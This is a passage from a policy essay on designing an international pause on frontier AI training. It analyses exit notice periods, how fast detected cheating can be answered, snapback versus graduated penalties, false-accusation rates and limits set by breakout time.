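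An agreement can also discourage unprovoked exits without confiscating anything. Investment treaties often have "survival clauses", which protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after a party leaves, as Helfer mentions. A pause agreement could similarly require a party that left without a verified trigger to admit inspectors for two more years. The party would be free to train, but its rivals would see what it was doing.

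### How long a response can take

A party that cheats in secret trains alone until the others have detected the breach, completed the procedure in the treaty and restarted their own work. If detection takes three months, the procedure takes 65 days (2.1 months) as in the Iran deal, and restarting takes one month, the cheating party trains alone for 6.1 months.

Months can be converted into capability using time horizons, which are measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 6.1 months is about 1.7 doublings. Public models had reached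 up to 27 hours, so a party that cheated from that starting point would reach about 87 hours, or more than two working weeks.

| Procedure after detection | Total months alone | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as the others may resume at once | 4 | 1.1 | 2.2-fold |
| Iran deal's 65 days | 6.1 | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| Four months' notice | 8 | 2.2 | 4.7-fold |
| Twelve months' notice | 16 | 4.4 | 22-fold |

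These figures exaggerate the cheat's lead in two ways. They assume that a secret project advances as fast as the whole industry, although it would probably have fewer chips and fewer rivals to learn from. They also assume that the honest parties make no progress, although a compute cap would still let them improve their data and algorithms. However, three months for detection could be too optimistic. If inspectors needed nine, the cheat would have 12.1 months alone even under the Iran timetable, or about 3.4 doublings. Negotiators can shorten a procedure by changing the text, but faster detection requires giving inspectors better access.

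The parties need to be able to resume development before an outsider catches up, so the notice period plus the restart time must not exceed the time the outsider needs to do so. Assuming a one-month restart, four months' notice is short enough if the outsider needs at least five months, and twelve months' notice only if it needs at least thirteen. Suppose China stayed outside a pause and was seven months behind the United States, which is Finke's estimate of the present gap. With four months' notice, the United States could resume two months before China caught up, but with twelve months' notice it could not resume until six months after.

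Finke chose four months to match the fastest recent construction of a data centre, but that leaves no time for restarting. On the assumptions here, three months would be safer. Even then, the party would resume work only on the day the outsider caught up, and it would need more time to train a better model.

A long notice period also forces governments to decide early. With twelve months' notice, a cautious party would have to announce its withdrawal thirteen months before the outsider could catch up, when the evidence was still poor. Some would give notice just in case, and each announcement would alarm the other parties. A better rule would require about three months' notice after a verified trigger and twelve months' notice from a party that has simply changed its mind. The others need more warning in the second case because, without an outsider or a proven breach, they have no other sign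 of trouble.

### Whether snapback suits AI

When a breach of an AI pause restores every party's right to train, the violator loses its advantage, but the danger that led to the pause returns for everyone, including countries that never had an AI industry. The 2025 snapback, by contrast, penalised Iran. A similar response to Iran would have freed its neighbours to build nuclear weapons, and few people would have called that a penalty.

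The theory of repeated games explains why people propose such a threat anyway. Rosendorff and Milner give the condition under which the threat of ending cooperation for ever after any defection keeps two players honest. In the earlier example with developers A and B, a joint pause was worth 3 a month, racing alone 4 and a mutual race 1. The threat then works if B gives next month's payoff at least a third of the weight it gives this month's. If B can race alone for six months before A reacts, the required weight rises to 83%, which most governments would still meet. But this assumes that there is always a later month in which to punish B. A government that expects a secret project to give it a decisive lead within six months has little reason to fear A's response after that.

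The threat is also hard to believe when the violator has already stopped. If B gives up its secret training and A resumes anyway, A turns a joint pause worth 3 to each into a race worth 1 to each. If B refuses to stop, A gets 0 by staying paused and 1 by racing, so it has good reason to resume. The right to train therefore makes much more sense as protection against a violator that carries on than as punishment for a past breach.

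The parties have milder options than full release.

| Response | Effect on the violator | Effect on the danger | If the accusation was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated penalties | Its costs rise in steps | No increase, if it stops | The others lift the penalties |
| Proportional loosening | It loses its lead | Rises to the violator's level | The larger models already exist |
| Full release | It loses its lead and faces an open race | Rises without limit | The race has restarted |

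Graduated penalties might begin with extra inspections and continue through tariffs to a ban on chip exports. Unlike the Iran deal's snapback, they can match the size of the breach. But they are slow, and a determined cheat keeps training while the others move from one step to the next. They also require each side to have something the other wants, as the United States and China do with chips and critical minerals. And they may put states off joining. In the sample that Peacock and colleagues studied, the odds of signature were about 85% lower for agreements that allowed sanctions or revocation for non-compliance.

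Proportional loosening, which the naval powers tried with their escalator clauses, removes the violator's lead while giving up less safety than full release. It needs to be paired with a penalty, because otherwise a party that wanted a higher limit would have an easy way to get one. If inspectors can't determine the size of the violator's training run, full release may be the only protection left.

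#### False alarms

The risk of a false accusation is a strong argument against releasing everyone automatically. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a party has a 10% chance of cheating in any year, that inspectors catch 80% of cheats and that they wrongly accuse 5% of honest parties. Then 36% of their accusations will be false. If a second, independent inspection must confirm the first, about 3% will be false, but the inspectors will catch only 64% of cheats. A second inspection that took two months would also give a cheat time for another 0.6 of a doubling.

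A false accusation does limited harm if the response is a tariff, but if the response is to resume training, a correction two months later may come too late.

#### The case for a harsh threat

People who favour full release can reply that a threat deters no one if it is never carried out, and that governments will always find a reason to put off a gradual response. The Europeans' six-year delay in using the snapback against Iran gives this reply some support, although the delay was partly due to the severity of the penalty. A government that believed an AI race might kill everyone would probably hesitate even longer before restarting one. The reply therefore supports making the first penalties automatic more than it supports making them extreme.

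The responses would work best in sequence. On a first accusation, the other parties could suspend chip deliveries, which they can easily resume. Once a second inspection confirmed the breach, heavier sanctions would return without a vote, and the violator would have 30 days to stop training and delete the model. If it refused, the limit for all parties would rise to the violator's level. The others would be fully released from their obligations only if the violator expelled the inspectors. With three months for detection, two for confirmation, one for the ultimatum and one for the others to restart training, the violator would have seven months alone above the limit. Letting the others prepare their data centres during the ultimatum would cut this to six, about the same as under the Iran timetable.

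### Designing a pause around breakout time

Six months may be acceptable or disastrous, depending on how close the violator was to a dangerous capability when the violation began. A proposal published online shortly before the US–China summit of September 2026 would therefore build the pause around breakout time, as the negotiators of the Iran deal did. Negotiators would set the limit low enough that a skilled and well-funded violator would need two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, even if some models above the limit were safe in themselves. Dangerous models are those that could improve themselves without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

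The idea rests on a difference between AI and uranium. AI models help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability may take less time than the fifth before it. A harmless model can therefore still be too close to a dangerous one. The parties could lengthen breakout time by permitting only weaker models, allowing each developer fewer chips, or both. They could also adjust the limit later. For example, if someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority running the pause could order developers to delete their strongest models.

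The main difficulty is that nobody can calculate breakout time for AI as engineers could for Iran. The proposal therefore aims for three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one. A response on the Iran timetable would take 6.1 months, which fits within one year, but detection followed by twelve months' notice and a restart would take 16 months, which is four months too long.

Meeting the target might also require drastic cuts. The proposal's author guessed in September that AI capable of fully improving itself was one to two years away, and wanted developers to delete OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. But nobody can delete every copy of a model that the public can download, and the author put the best of those models six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Deleting every closed model would then give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. The lower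 end is less than two years, so the parties would probably have to reduce their stocks of chips as well. Companies have released stronger models since September, so the cuts would now have to be larger.

Any government would find it hard to accept a power to order deletions whenever an estimate changed, and a party that had just lost its best models would have a new reason to leave. Governments would more easily agree to a fixed limit with a wide margin, though it would need revision as algorithms improved.

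Even a rough estimate of breakout time would help negotiators choose exit terms, because breakout time limits how much delay those terms can safely allow. If a violator would need two years to break out, the other parties have time for a second inspection, an ultimatum and sanctions before they consider resuming training. If it would need six months, they may have to resume based on the first accusation, even though more than a third of accusations at that stage could be false.
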